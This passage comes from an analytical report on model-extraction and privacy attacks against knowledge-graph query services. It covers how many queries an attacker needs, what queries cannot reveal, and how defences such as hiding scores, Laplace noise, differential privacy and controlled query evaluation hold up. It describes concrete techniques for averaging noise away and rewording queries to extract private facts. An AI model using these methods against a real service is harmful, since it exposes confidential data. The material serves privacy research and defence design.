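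Richer answers can reduce the number of queries. Kannan, Mathieu and Zhou (2014), in *Near-Linear Query Complexity for Graph Inference*, showed that the number grows only slightly faster than n for undirected graphs with a limited number of links per node, if the service returns a shortest path between two nodes. In *Optimal Graph Reconstruction by Counting Connected Components in Induced Subgraphs*, by Black, Mazumdar and colleagues (2025), the user chooses a set of nodes and learns how many separate pieces they form. If the user can choose each query based on earlier answers, order m log n / log m queries are necessary and sufficient for a graph with m links. If the user must choose all the queries in advance, the number needed is again of order n², even for sparse graphs.

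### Why KGX can need fewer queries

These bounds don't apply directly to KGX. In the theory, a user can name any node, but KGX cannot name the hidden entities, so the tree method could not begin to place them. However, a path query specifies the relations along the way, which makes a positive answer much more informative than "some path exists". The query also returns a list of entities, and the attacker starts with public facts.

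The biggest difference is that KGX does not have to be exact. On a caterpillar with 1,000 nodes, the theory requires a user to find the extra link, which can take up to 125,000 queries. KGX could leave that link out and still recover 999 of the 1,000 links with no false ones, a recall of 99.9%. A provider therefore can't rely much on worst-case bounds like this one.

Counting arguments are harder to escape, because even an approximate copy contains a lot of information.

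### A counting check on the CyberKG result

The following calculation does not come from Xi or any of the other papers. CyberKG has 3,131 hidden entities and 178,000 entities in all, which makes about 557 million possible pairs of a hidden entity and another entity. The private part has 113,749 facts. If these could fall on any of the pairs, specifying them would take

log₂ C(557 million, 113,749) ≈ 1.6 million bits,

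where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from N. That is nearly 14 bits per fact, before adding any information about which relation each fact uses. Leaving the hidden entities unnamed saves only about 32,000 bits.

KGX had 250,000 extraction queries. If each answer were yes or no, the answers would carry at most 250,000 bits, less than a sixth of the total. The errors in KGX's copy do not explain the difference, because marking the false facts and adding the missing ones would take about 280,000 bits, which leaves about 1.3 million in the copy itself. The gap is wider on UMLS, where the graph takes about 9.5 million bits to specify and KGX had 500,000 extraction queries.

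Real facts follow patterns, which must account for some of the gap. A software flaw often affects several versions of the same product, so one link helps to predict others. Categories also narrow the choice. If only 10,000 of CyberKG's entities could be neighbours of a flaw, the total would fall from 1.6 million bits to 1.1 million. KGX can learn these patterns from the surrogate and use them to choose its proposals. But the private facts would all fit into 250,000 bits only if they were predictable enough to need just 2.2 bits each.

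The answer lists could carry many times the information needed to fill the rest of the gap. An ordered list of ten entities out of 178,000 can carry up to 174 bits, or about 44 million bits over 250,000 queries. The real amount is much smaller, because many answers are predictable or only fill out the list. KGX would use little of this information if it checked only whether one intended answer had a good score, but the UMLS totals suggest that it used more.

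Lenient grading is a weaker explanation for the main run. If the grader must pair each extracted entity with a different real one, it has only about 30,000 bits of freedom in choosing the best pairing. But in the run without merging, a grader that could assign each of the 94,490 extracted entities to any real one would have about 1.1 million bits of freedom.

A provider's best defence depends on how much the lists contribute. A query cap cannot protect facts that are predictable anyway, but if the lists supply most of the information, shortening them would reduce the leak more than slowing the service would. Xi could measure their contribution by running KGX with yes-or-no answers instead of lists.

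## What can no number of queries recover?

On Google's API, KGX's recall was still growing when the queries ran out, so more queries would have recovered some of what it missed. The extra link in a caterpillar can also be found, though it may take 125,000 queries. Other features of a hidden graph cannot be recovered with any number of queries. To prove this for a given feature, it is enough to find two graphs that differ in that feature but produce the same answers to every query the service accepts. This is easiest for a lookup service, whose answers follow exactly from the stored facts.

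### Names

No number of queries can recover the names of g1 and g2. No answer contains either name, so every answer would stay the same if the provider renamed g1 and g2 without changing their links.

This holds only if the service also refuses hidden entities as anchors. The filter Xi describes acts on answers, and real genes have published names. If the service accepted such a name as an anchor, a user could ask which diseases are linked to that gene, and the filter would let the diseases through because they are public. Someone with a list of gene names could then copy the private facts, including the gene names, one gene at a time.

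If the service does refuse them, the attacker needs outside evidence. Xi suggests that a specialist could search threat reports for relations between flaws, software and countermeasures, and compare these with the software and countermeasures linked to an unnamed flaw in the extracted graph.

The comparison works best if the neighbours are distinctive. The UMLS test hid 17,475 genes. Suppose a public database lists every drug's targets and each drug acts on ten of these genes. Knowing one drug that acts on x leaves ten candidates. If two drugs act on x and their other targets are unrelated, they share a second target in about one in 200 cases, so two drugs would usually identify the gene. But real drugs that share one target often share others, so the attacker may be left with a family of related genes. A common disease linked to thousands of genes narrows the list much less.

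The outside source needs to contain only enough facts to identify a hidden entity. The hidden genes in UMLS had about 37 private facts each. If the literature records three of them, and those three fit only one gene, an attacker can attach the gene's name to the other 34 as well. The match would have to tolerate errors, since about 14% of the facts that KGX extracted from UMLS were false.

An unpublished software flaw may have no outside record to match it against, but an attacker could still learn where to look from its links to a product and a type of weakness.

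### The number of hidden entities

Now add a gene g3 to the toy graph, with two facts:

- D2 –acts-on→ g3
- g3 –linked-to→ E1

In the earlier table of eight path queries, g3 joins the unseen middle entities in four rows. It changes none of the answers, because g1 already connects everything that g3 connects. Conjunctive queries don't reveal g3 either, however many anchors they have.

To see why, let h be a map that sends g3 to g1 and every other entity to itself. It turns the two new facts into D2 –acts-on→ g1 and g1 –linked-to→ E1, which are already in the toy graph, and leaves all other facts unchanged. So h is a homomorphism from the larger graph to the toy graph, meaning that it turns every fact of the first into a fact of the second. Mapping each entity of the toy graph to itself gives a homomorphism in the opposite direction, because the toy graph is part of the larger graph.

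Let G and G′ be two graphs with the same public entities. If there are homomorphisms from G to G′ and from G′ to G that both leave every public entity fixed, then every conjunctive query with public anchors has the same public answers on G and G′.

The proof takes a few lines:

1. Suppose the public entity t answers a query on G. Then some assignment f gives each variable an entity of G, with f(T) = t, so that for every condition r(u, v) in the query, r(f(u), f(v)) is a fact of G. Anchors stand for themselves.
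2. Apply the homomorphism h from G to G′. Each of those facts becomes r(h(f(u)), h(f(v))), which is a fact of G′.
3. Since h leaves the anchors and t fixed, t also answers the query on G′.
4. The homomorphism from G′ to G gives the reverse, so the answers are the same.

Reverse relations don't help, because h preserves a fact whichever direction a query follows it. Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help either. The first answer is the same for both graphs, so the attacker's second query is the same too, and so on. *Adaptive Query Algorithms for Relational Structures Based on Homomorphism Counts* (ten Cate, Kolaitis and Kristjánsson, 2025) studies this strategy in detail.

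The idea goes back to Chandra and Merlin (1977), who wanted to speed up queries by removing redundant conditions. In *Optimal Implementation of Conjunctive Queries in Relational Data Bases*, they proved that two conjunctive queries have the same answers on every database exactly when each has a homomorphism to the other, with constants fixed. One of their examples has nine conditions on six variables, but all nine fold into one, so a single stored fact is enough to satisfy the query. Replacing each hidden entity in a private graph with a variable turns the graph into such a query, and g3 is then a variable that folds onto another.

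This correspondence also shows that the limit is exact. A single query can encode all of G, with a variable for each hidden entity and one public entity as the target. If that public entity is also an answer on G′, the variable assignment that produces this answer is a homomorphism from G to G′. So if there is no homomorphism in one direction, some conjunctive query has different answers on the two graphs, though it may be far too large for a real service.

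The attacker can learn only the smallest graph to which the true one folds. Ten Cate, Chiticariu and colleagues (2009) call this the core in *Laconic schema mappings*. They work with databases in which placeholders stand for unknown values and are left out of the answers, much as hidden entities are here. Two such databases have homomorphisms in both directions exactly when their cores are identical apart from the placeholders' names.

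The toy graph is the core of the graph with g3. Even an attacker who made no mistakes on the larger graph could establish only the toy graph, which has two of the three genes and five of the seven facts. They could prove there are at least two genes but could never rule out more. *When do homomorphism counts help in query algorithms?* (ten Cate, Dalmau and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example, in which yes-or-no conjunctive queries cannot test whether a relation contains exactly five facts.

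A hidden entity with dozens of links is less likely to be redundant in this way, since another entity would have to share all of them. But some graphs may contain many redundant entities. For example, two flaws in the same version of a program, with the same type of weakness and the same patch, could have identical links.

### Questions that would reveal the extra gene

The result covers only conditions joined by "and", and only a plain list of answers. Other questions can reveal g3. The last column of this table shows what happens if the extra gene is instead a twin of g1, with exactly the same three links:

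| Question | Toy graph | With g3 | With a twin of g1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which diseases have a link to a gene that D2 acts on? | E1, E2 | E1, E2 | E1, E2 |
| Which have a link to a gene that D2 acts on and D1 does not? | E2 | E1, E2 | E2 |
| Which have links to two different genes that D2 acts on? | none | E1 | E1 |
| How many genes connect D2 to E1? | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The second question uses negation. BetaE, the model behind the YAGO test, can process negation, but KGX builds only conjunctive queries, so it would not generate this question. Negation reveals g3 but not the twin, because D1 also acts on the twin.

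A service could easily reveal the count in the last row by accident. By default, a SPARQL query returns one row for each match, so if the filter deleted the column of genes but kept the rows, E1 would appear twice. *Lovász Theorems for Modal Languages* (2024) gives a version of a theorem by László Lovász in which some entities are fixed. Under this version, two finite graphs that give the same count for every pattern are identical except for the names of the other entities. An attacker with unlimited counting queries could therefore recover everything about the hidden graph except those names.

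### One shared entity or several?

Take two drugs, A and B, and a disease E. In the first graph, both drugs act on a single hidden gene, which has a link to E. The second graph has three hidden genes:

- A and B both act on the first, which has no link to a disease.
- A acts on the second, which has a link to E.
- B acts on the third, which has a link to E.

No path query can tell these two graphs apart. A path from either drug can reach E in both. With reverse relations, a path can also go from A to a gene and back to B, but the drugs share a gene in both graphs, so that doesn't help. (It would help if the second graph lacked the first gene, since then A would lead back only to itself.)

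The query that separates them requires both drugs to act on the same gene:

T . ∃V : acts-on(A, V) ∧ acts-on(B, V) ∧ linked-to(V, T).

This query, which KGX uses for merging, returns E on the first graph and nothing on the second, so it distinguishes the two. The earlier example with three drugs shows, however, that larger groups need more anchors.

Mathematicians study the same ambiguity in hypergraphs, where a single link, or hyperedge, can join any number of nodes. Here, each hidden gene acts as a hyperedge that joins its public neighbours. Two-hop path queries reveal only which pairs of neighbours share a gene, and this network of pairs is the hypergraph's projection. *From Graphs to Hypergraphs* (2024) gives a test for whether every set of mutually connected nodes that cannot be enlarged is a real hyperedge. For any three hyperedges, some hyperedge must contain every node that at least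 two of them share. The graph with three genes fails the test because each pair of its genes shares one of A, B and E, but no gene links to all three.

Such triangles may be rare in a sparse graph. *Thresholds for Reconstruction of Random Hypergraphs From Graph Projections* (2025) determines precisely how dense random three-node hyperedges can be before recovering them from pairs becomes infeasible. Morgan and Guo (2026), in *Achievability of Heterogeneous Hypergraph Recovery from its Graph Projection*, give conditions for recovery when hyperedges differ in size, as the neighbourhoods of genes do. But real genes do not form random hyperedges, because related drugs act on overlapping sets of genes. This overlap probably makes misleading triangles more common.

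Queries with enough anchors remove the triangles but cannot detect nested groups. The neighbours of g3 (D2 and E1) are also neighbours of g1, so g3 is invisible. If a gene has ten public neighbours, they form 1,022 smaller non-empty groups. Each of these could be the neighbours of another hidden gene without changing any answer.

Links between hidden entities cause a further problem if the service restricts the shape of its queries. According to *Rethinking Complex Queries on Knowledge Graphs with Neural Link Predictors* (2023), the usual methods handle only tree-shaped queries, in which branches meet on the way to the target but never split and rejoin. Suppose that drug D acts on genes a and b, and disease E has links to genes c and d. There are two ways to join the genes:

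| Graph | Gene a | Gene b |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel | activates c, binds to c | activates d, binds to d |
| Crossed | activates c, binds to d | activates d, binds to c |

Tree-shaped queries give the same answers on both graphs, since D leads to both c and d by either relation. To separate them, the attacker must ask for one gene that both activates and binds to the same other gene:

T . ∃V, W : acts-on(D, V) ∧ activates(V, W) ∧ binds-to(V, W) ∧ linked-to(W, T).

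E is an answer only on the parallel graph. *EFO_k-CQA* (2023) extends query answering to queries of this shape, such as one asking for two people who are both colleagues and co-authors. On a service that accepts only tree-shaped queries, the parallel and crossed graphs would remain indistinguishable.

### Dead ends and duplicate links

A path query can detect a hidden entity only if the path ends at a public one. Suppose a drug D3 acts on a hidden gene g5 that has no other links. If the service accepts only forward relations, every path into g5 stops there and the filter deletes the answer. If it also accepts reverse relations, following acts-on from D3 and then acts-on⁻¹ returns D3. On a lookup service, this proves that D3 acts on at least one gene, but the answer would be the same if there were several such genes.

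On an embedding service, even that proof may fail. In the made-up embedding used earlier, acts-on adds (1, 0) to a position. If acts-on⁻¹ subtracts (1, 0), applying one after the other returns every drug to its own position, whether or not the graph records a gene for it.

Some hidden entities are too deep for any query to reach. If a hidden entity is k links from the nearest public one, a path through it between public entities needs at least 2k hops. A service that capped paths at four hops would hide every entity more than two links from a public one. Raising the cap doesn't expose a hidden cluster with no links to the public part, because every path starts at a public anchor. A graph database that accepted a condition without an anchor, such as "and some entity activates another", might still reveal that the cluster exists if no other part of the graph used that relation.

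The reachability queries studied in the theory of graph reconstruction have a different limit, even when every node has a name. In Wang and Honorio's three-node example, links run from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3. A path then leads from 1 to 3 with or without a direct link between them, so no reachability query can detect the direct link. Most of the theoretical results therefore exclude links that duplicate a longer path.

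Loops make even more of the graph unrecoverable. Janardhanan and Reyzin note that if every node in a group can reach every other, queries cannot recover all the links within the group. For example, if ten nodes form a one-way ring, the answer to every query about them is yes, whichever of the 362,880 possible orders the ring has.

Xi's path queries specify the relations and the number of hops, so they can distinguish a direct link from a longer route. A one-hop query from node 1 would return node 3 only if the direct link existed. SPARQL also has an operator for "one or more hops", and a service that offered only this operator would again hide duplicate links.

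### Stored facts and predicted facts

An embedding service's answers depend on what its model has learned, which may differ from what the provider has stored. KGX recovers what the model ranks highly, so it may mislead an attacker who wants to know what is true in the world or what the provider has recorded.

If the model predicts that D1 acts on g2, KGX may extract a fact that the provider never stored. KGX may also miss a stored fact that fits the embeddings badly, because its answers may fall outside the top ten, which makes the paths through it fail the check. In Xi's illustration from CyberKG, the copy made with 500,000 queries still lacked a stored launch-by link between "code-execution" and the flaw CVE-2022-22013. It doesn't show whether the model had failed to learn the link or KGX had never tried a suitable path. More queries would fix only the second problem.

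The homomorphism result does not carry over exactly to such a service. Adding g3 changes the training data, so it would probably shift some scores. But the attacker has no model trained without g3 to compare against. Even with one, a small difference would be hard to interpret, because random variation in training can also shift scores.

An attacker could estimate how often the model confirms facts that are not in the graph by testing it on a public region whose stored facts are all known. That error rate wouldn't show which of the extracted private facts were predictions.

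How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. A rival reasoning service could use a correct prediction just as well as a stored fact. But a prediction that a company's system has a flaw does not show that the company knows about the flaw.

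## Does hiding or blurring confidence scores protect the graph?

Xi tested two ways a provider could make its answers less informative. Removing the confidence scores and shuffling the answers did little to stop KGX. Adding heavy random noise to the scores stopped it, but also spoiled the answers for other users.

### Hiding the scores

In the test without scores, the service returned its top k answers in random order. With k at 7 or more, KGX had a recall close to 1.0 and a precision of around 0.74 on CyberKG. KGX could work without scores because it can check a path by running it backwards, which only requires knowing whether an entity is on the list, regardless of its position.

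Hiding the scores left the attacker with a more complete but less accurate copy than in the main CyberKG run. Recall was higher than the main run's 0.85 for entities and 0.90 for facts, while precision was lower than its 0.94 for entities and 0.82 for facts. The backward check is probably more lenient than the score threshold, so it accepts more true paths but also more false ones.

Shuffling costs ordinary users more than it costs KGX. If the right answer would have come first in a list of ten, its average reciprocal rank after shuffling is

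(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10) / 10 ≈ 0.29.

Users may also be able to undo the shuffle. If they can choose the list's length, as on Google's API, they can request one answer, then two, then three, and note which entity is new each time.

Very short lists hinder KGX much more. Suppose the toy service returned only one answer per query. Genes connect drug D1 to disease E1, and drug D2 to diseases E1 and E2. The backward check would then accept a pair only if each was the other's single answer, so E1 could pair with D1 or D2 but not both. At most two pairs would pass, and they would have no drug or disease in common. KGX compares only paths that share an end, so it would have nothing to merge.

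But a researcher who asked about D2 would also see only one of its two diseases. A two-hop query can have over a hundred correct answers, so a list of one could show less than 1% of them. Xi accepts that, for this reason, a small k is not always feasible.

An attacker might also get past a short list by adding public conditions to the query. If drug D3 treats E2 but not E1, the attacker can ask for diseases that D3 treats and that are linked to a gene D2 acts on, which leaves E2 as the only correct answer. Other public conditions would reveal other diseases, but this would take more queries. Xi did not test this approach.

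### Adding noise to the scores

For the other defence, Xi kept the scores but added a random number to each, drawn from a Laplace distribution. Its density is

p(x) = (1/2b) · e^(−|x|/b),

where b is the scale and the standard deviation is √2 · b. Small values are the most likely, and positive and negative ones are equally common.

The method comes from differential privacy, a mathematical standard for releasing statistics about confidential data. There the scale is

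b = Δ/ε,

where Δ, the sensitivity, is the most that one record can change the true number, and ε sets the strength of the protection. A smaller ε means more noise. With Δ = 1, an ε of 0.01 gives a scale of 100.

At ε = 0.01, KGX could no longer extract the private part, but the mean reciprocal rank of the service's own answers on CyberKG also fell to 0.2 or less. Xi's abstract describes noise as often ineffective against KGX, but this result suggests that enough noise does work and that few providers could accept the resulting loss in answer quality.

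A simple model shows how the attack weakens as the noise grows. Suppose that before the noise, every true answer scores g higher than every false one. The attacker collects 1,000 noisy false scores and sets the threshold above them all. The noise typically raises this threshold by about b · ln(500), or 6.2b. A true answer then passes with a probability of about e^(g/b)/1000, as long as g is no more than 6.2b:

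| Lead of true answers before noise | ε, if Δ = 1 and the lead is 1 | True answers that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2b | 6.2 | 50% |
| 5b | 5 | 15% |
| 3b | 3 | 2% |
| b | 1 | 0.3% |

The attacker could lower the threshold, but many more false answers would then pass as well.

Noise that removes a true answer from an attacker's list also removes it from a researcher's, because both send the same kinds of query. If the service adds noise of scale b to the scores of all 178,000 entities in CyberKG before it picks the top ten, the tenth-highest noise value is about 9.1b. A true answer must then outscore the other entities by roughly that much before noise to make the list half the time.

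A provider could keep the ranking accurate by adding noise only to the displayed scores. An attacker using KGX could then ignore the scores and go back to reverse queries.

The effect of a given ε also depends on the size of the scores. Google's API has returned scores as low as 0.0879 and as high as 4850 for a best answer. Noise with a scale of 100 would overwhelm the lower score but barely change the higher one.

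### Averaging the noise away

If the service draws fresh noise for every request, an attacker can repeat a query and average the scores. After n repeats, the standard error of the average is

√2 · b / √n.

With b = 0.5, it takes 200 repeats per path to bring this down to 0.05, so a budget of 500,000 queries can check 2,500 paths. At two facts per path, that covers at most 5,000 facts, or about 4% of CyberKG's private part. Even noise that an attacker can remove therefore has the same effect as a much lower query limit.

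The attacker can halve the number of repeats by using the median, which estimates the score more precisely than the mean when the noise is Laplace. About 100 repeats per path would then be enough, which allows 5,000 paths. But the number of repeats needed grows with the square of the noise scale. At a scale of 100, averaging to within 0.05 would take 8 million repeats for a single path.

If the noise also determines which ten entities make the list, averaging overestimates E1's score, because the attacker sees that score only when the noise has been favourable. Counting how often E1 appears would avoid this bias.

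### Fixing the noise for each query

A service can stop simple averaging by adding the same noise every time a query is repeated. It can do this without storing anything by seeding its random number generator with the query text.

Diffix, a commercial system from Aircloak, used this idea to protect databases about people. It was meant to answer an unlimited number of counting queries, such as how many people in a postcode have a certain illness. Part of the noise it added to each answer depended on the wording of each condition in the query. The rest depended on the condition and on the exact set of people who matched the whole query.

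Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues (2018), in *When the Signal is in the Noise*, turned this design against itself. Suppose Bob is the only person aged 37 in a postcode, and an attacker wants to know whether Bob has HIV. The attacker requests two counts:

- people in the postcode without HIV
- people in the postcode without HIV who are not 37

If Bob has HIV, both counts cover the same people, so most of the noise is identical and cancels when the attacker subtracts one count from the other. If Bob does not have HIV, the two sets differ by one person and much of the noise is different.

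The attacker then adds a dummy condition that excludes nobody, and repeats the comparison with other dummy conditions. If Bob has HIV, the difference stays the same apart from rounding; otherwise it varies. On four real datasets, this attack inferred private attributes with 93.3% to 97.1% accuracy, using a median of 304 queries per person. A version that targeted 55.4% of the people needed at most 32 queries per person and was 91.7% accurate.

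*Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms* (Asghar and Kaafar, 2019) describes a related weakness in the algorithm behind TableBuilder, the Australian statistics bureau's online tool for census data. The algorithm adds the same noise to any two queries that match the same people. But queries that match different people can have the same true answer, so an attacker can average their noisy answers to estimate it. With noise of up to 2 in either direction, the attack recovered the true counts for a whole column of a synthetic dataset using 400 queries per value. It also recovered small counts that the algorithm had replaced with zero. Asghar and Kaafar recommend increasing the noise as the number of queries grows.

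Similar tricks should work on a knowledge graph. Suppose it is public that drugs D3, D4 and D5 all treat disease E1. The attacker can ask for diseases that are linked to a gene D1 acts on and that D3 treats, then repeat the query with D4 and again with D5 in place of D3. E1 is a correct answer to all three queries if a gene connects it to D1, and to none otherwise. Each query gets its own noise because the wording differs.

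The provider could catch some rewordings by simplifying each query before choosing the noise, using Chandra and Merlin's method to remove conditions that are redundant on every database. But D3, D4 and D5 are interchangeable here only because of what the graph contains, and the queries have different answers for other diseases.

On an embedding service, the three queries would also get slightly different scores before the service adds noise. Averaging cannot remove an error that the model makes in all three. An attacker would have to calibrate the average on public paths, much as KGX calibrates its threshold.

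Xi suggests that KGX can itself cancel noise by combining related queries, but does not measure how much this helps. The cancellation was evidently not enough to overcome the noise at ε = 0.01.

### What does the noise guarantee?

Noise can defeat one attack without guaranteeing protection against others. Differential privacy offers a guarantee that does not depend on the attacker's method. Take any two databases x and x′ that differ in one record. A randomised procedure M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every possible output y,

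P[M(x) = y] ≤ e^ε · P[M(x′) = y].

For a knowledge graph, the two databases could be the graph with and without one fact. At ε = 0.01, every answer would be at most about 1% more likely with the fact than without it, so a user could learn little about that fact from any single answer.

To get this guarantee, the provider has to know the sensitivity, which is how far one fact can move a score. That is difficult for an embedding service, because retraining without one fact can shift every embedding. Xi gives no bound on the sensitivity, so the ε in the test describes an amount of noise and does not establish a guarantee for the graph.

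Even with a correct bound, the protection weakens with each query. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, proves the basic rule, which is that the ε values add up. If each of 500,000 queries releases one score at ε = 0.01, the total is

500,000 × 0.01 = 5,000.

The guarantee then allows an outcome to be e^5000 times as likely with a fact as without it, which is no protection at all.

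A less pessimistic rule ignores very unlikely outcomes. According to the advanced composition theorem, as *Advances in Differential Privacy and Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024) gives it, k queries have a total of

ε′ = √(2k · ln(1/δ)) · ε + kε(e^ε − 1),

where δ is roughly the probability that the guarantee fails. With δ = 10⁻⁶, the first term is about 37 and the second about 50, so the total is about 87. Some summaries keep only the first term, which grows with the square root of k. *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy* (2021) states that shorter form only for k below 1/ε², which is 10,000 queries here.

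A tighter formula in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) lowers the total to about 62, which still allows a factor of about 10²⁷.

Under the advanced rule, a provider that used ε = 0.01 per query could answer only about 340 queries while keeping the total at 1. To answer all 500,000, it would need an ε of about 0.00026 per query, which would add about 38 times as much noise as the 0.01 setting that already spoiled the rankings. The limit would also have to cover all users together, because they could pool their answers.

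These totals assume that each query returns one score and that only one fact needs protection. Returning a list of ten separately noised scores uses up the allowance faster. Hiding everything about an entity is harder, since one entity can have dozens of private facts.

The total of 87 is an upper limit on the leak, so it does not prove that an attacker can recover the graph, and KGX recovered little at that noise level. The rule also assumes that every answer could depend on the same fact. On a lookup service, most queries have nothing to do with whether D1 acts on g1. If only 1,000 queries depended on that fact, its total would be about 1.8. Queries to an embedding service can't be separated as easily, because one fact can affect every score.

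### How much noise do many queries require?

Dinur and Nissim showed in 2003 that accurate answers to too many questions can reveal a database's contents. They considered a database with one secret yes or no for each of n people. The user picks any group and gets the number of yeses in it, plus some noise. *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (Cohen and Nissim, 2018) summarises their finding that an attacker can reconstruct all but a small fraction of the secrets if the noise grows more slowly than √n.

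The attacker looks for a set of secrets that fits the noisy answers. If a set is wrong about m people, its count for a random group typically differs from the true count by an amount on the order of √m, so noise much smaller than √n cannot hide errors about a large share of the n people.

Dwork and Nissim, in *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases*, state the same result in terms of the number of queries. If that number grows at least as fast as the database, the noise needed to avoid a breach makes the database almost useless.

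Cohen and Nissim tried such an attack on Diffix, with real data on bank loans. They used arithmetic on the client numbers to pick groups that were random enough, and sent 3,500 queries for each of four sets of 73 to 142 clients. Although Diffix added noise with a standard deviation of 4, they recovered the secret for every client in all four sets. Aircloak reported that it had fixed the weakness. A later version, described in *Diffix Elm* (2022), does not let users specify which individuals a count includes. A reasoning service could hardly copy that fix, because its users have to choose the entities they ask about.

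The theorem does not apply directly to KGX. An attacker who cannot name the hidden genes cannot pick groups of them. The answers also have the wrong form. *The Power of Linear Reconstruction Attacks* (2012) describes attacks that turn the released data into approximate linear equations in the secrets. In the toy graph, the number of genes that connect D1 to E1 is

Σ acts-on(D1, g) · linked-to(g, E1),

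where the sum runs over all genes g, and each factor is 1 if the fact exists and 0 if it does not. When both relations are private, every term multiplies two unknowns. A service that returns a ranked list does not even give the sum.

The setting would be much closer if the genes' names and their links to diseases were public, and only the drugs' links to genes were private. Each disease would then select a known group of genes, and each noisy count would be a linear equation in D1's secrets. If n is 17,475, the number of genes Xi hid in UMLS, √n is about 132. If the diseases selected enough different groups, a provider might need noise of that order to prevent reconstruction, even when the true count was only three or four.

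## Can a service be built so that its answers do not give the private part away?

A service can protect the private part of its graph completely by computing every answer from the public part alone. It then answers every query identically for any two graphs that differ only in their private parts, so no number of queries can tell them apart. The filtering axiom of Denning and colleagues requires this. Such a service would have nothing to return on the toy graph, but a realistic graph also has public routes between entities, so the service would still work there, though less well.

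### What it costs to leave the private part out

Xi trained models with and without the private part on three graphs, then tested both on questions about public entities. On UMLS, the private part made up only about 13% of the facts, but including it raised mean reciprocal rank by more than 50%. A provider that left it out would therefore lower that score by over a third.

Some of that gain probably comes from better embeddings. Shared genes help a model represent similar drugs similarly, which also improves its answers about their side effects. But if the answers to some test questions depended on a hidden gene, part of the gain came from leaking private information. Xi describes the questions as relating only to the public part and doesn't separate the two effects.

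A provider could train one model on public facts for ordinary users and another on all the facts for licensed users. Ordinary users would get a weaker service, but their queries could not reach the private facts.

Deleted facts are harder to keep out of the answers. A lookup service stops using a fact as soon as the provider deletes it. In an embedding model, the fact has already shifted the embeddings of its two entities, which in turn influenced those of their neighbours, so the provider has no separate number to erase. Xi equates removing this influence with retraining the model, which is often impractical after every change.

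A service that answers only from public facts still cannot protect private facts that can be predicted from them. Bouguerra, Harrouche and colleagues (2026), in *Link Inference Attack on Privacy-Preserving Knowledge Graphs*, showed this without querying any service. They took a subset of Freebase and hid the genres of 30% of its films. Their attacker saw the rest of the graph, including the other films' genres, and trained a classifier on structural features such as how many neighbours a film and a genre share. The classifier's first choice was a correct genre for 74% of the 563 hidden films they tested. For award nominees, it was correct in 46% of cases. The attack failed on a relation with only 122 facts, though that test had just three cases.

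Bouguerra and colleagues compare these results with random guessing, which is a weak baseline for genres because guessing "drama" for every film would often be right. The attacker also needed visible examples of the hidden relation, which a provider that withheld every drug–gene fact would not supply. Still, a provider worried about predictable facts would have to withhold more of the graph, since no rule about answers can protect them.

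### Withholding only what would reveal a secret

A service that ignores the whole private part may protect more than the provider needs. Controlled query evaluation, a method from database research, withholds an answer only if the user could deduce a secret from it, either alone or combined with other answers. The provider lists the secrets in a policy, and a component called a censor determines what the service may return.

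A service that refuses dangerous questions can still leak private facts through its refusals. Suppose the policy protects the fact that a gene connects D1 to E1. A user asks whether a gene connects D1 to E2, and the service answers no. The user then asks about D1 and E1, and the service refuses. If it refuses only when the true answer is yes, the refusal reveals the connection. A safe service would have to refuse the second question whether the true answer was yes or no.

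The service could also give the false answer that no gene connects D1 to E1. Every later answer would then have to be consistent with it. If the user asked which diseases are linked to a gene that both drugs act on, the true answer, E1, would show that the earlier one was false.

A third option is to leave out some answers without telling the user. *Controlled Query Evaluation for Datalog and OWL 2 Profile Ontologies* (2015) defines a censor as a function that returns a subset of the true answers to each conjunctive query. The censor preserves confidentiality if all the answers it would ever return, combined with the general rules that users know, do not imply a secret. Because this condition covers every possible query, the protection holds however many queries a user makes. A censor is optimal if it could not return any more answers without breaking the condition.

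A policy can have several optimal censors. Suppose the provider will reveal that a gene connects D1 to E1, or that a gene connects D2 to E1, but not both, because the two together might help a specialist name the gene. One optimal censor reveals the first connection and another reveals the second. In *Controlled Query Evaluation through Epistemic Dependencies*, Cima, Lembo and colleagues (2024) avoid choosing between censors arbitrarily by returning only what follows from every optimal censor, so the service confirms neither connection.

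But now the user asks whether a gene connects E1 to D1 *or* D2. Both censors imply that the answer is yes, so the service confirms it. If only one connection existed, there would be no secret to protect, and the service would have confirmed that connection when asked. A user who knows how the service works can conclude that both exist. Cima and colleagues prove that their first rule is safe for queries that use only "and", and they use a counterexample of this form to show that it is not safe for queries that also use "or".

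Their second rule fixes the problem by having the service answer only from the statements that all the optimal censors share. The service no longer confirms the "or" question, because neither half is in the shared set. Cima and colleagues prove that, under this rule, for any finite set of queries, some other dataset containing no secrets would have produced exactly the same answers. Users therefore cannot be certain of a secret, even if they know how the service decides.

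The guarantee covers only what the policy states. Cima and colleagues write their rules with an operator K, for what the user knows. A rule can say, for example, that users may know of a patient's admission to hospital only if they also know that the patient has consented. A rule can also be a plain ban, such as this one for every drug d and gene v:

K acts-on(d, v) → false

It forbids users to know of any particular gene that a drug acts on it. Xi's answer filter does much the same, and KGX never breaks the rule, since it learns only that *some* gene is there. To stop KGX from connecting drugs to diseases, the provider needs a different rule, for every drug d and disease e:

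K ∃v (acts-on(d, v) ∧ linked-to(v, e)) → false

The service would then no longer return E1 for D1. It could still reveal which drugs share a gene, so the provider would need another rule to prevent that, and more rules for longer paths.

Enforcing a policy can also take a lot of computation. Cima and colleagues prove that, in general, deciding whether the service may confirm an answer is coNP-complete in the size of the data, so no known method is fast on every dataset. The problem is easy if the policy is acyclic, meaning that no chain of rules leads back to its starting point. The service can then build the policy into each query and run the rewritten query on an ordinary database. Both results assume a fixed policy, so they don't show how the work grows as the provider adds rules.

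A more basic limit is that this approach only stops the user from being certain of the secret. The alternative dataset has to be possible, but it can be so unlikely that the user is 99% sure of the secret while the service still meets its guarantee. This makes the method a poor fit for embedding services, whose answers never prove a fact but leak information by making some facts more likely than others.

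### Training a model to answer badly about private facts

Hu and colleagues designed a defence for embedding services. They keep the private facts in training but teach the model to get them wrong. For a query q, the model turns its scores into a probability p(q, v) for each candidate answer v. Training then minimises a sum of two losses:

L = L_public + β · L_private

L_public = −(average of log p over the public answers)

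L_private = average of log p over the private facts

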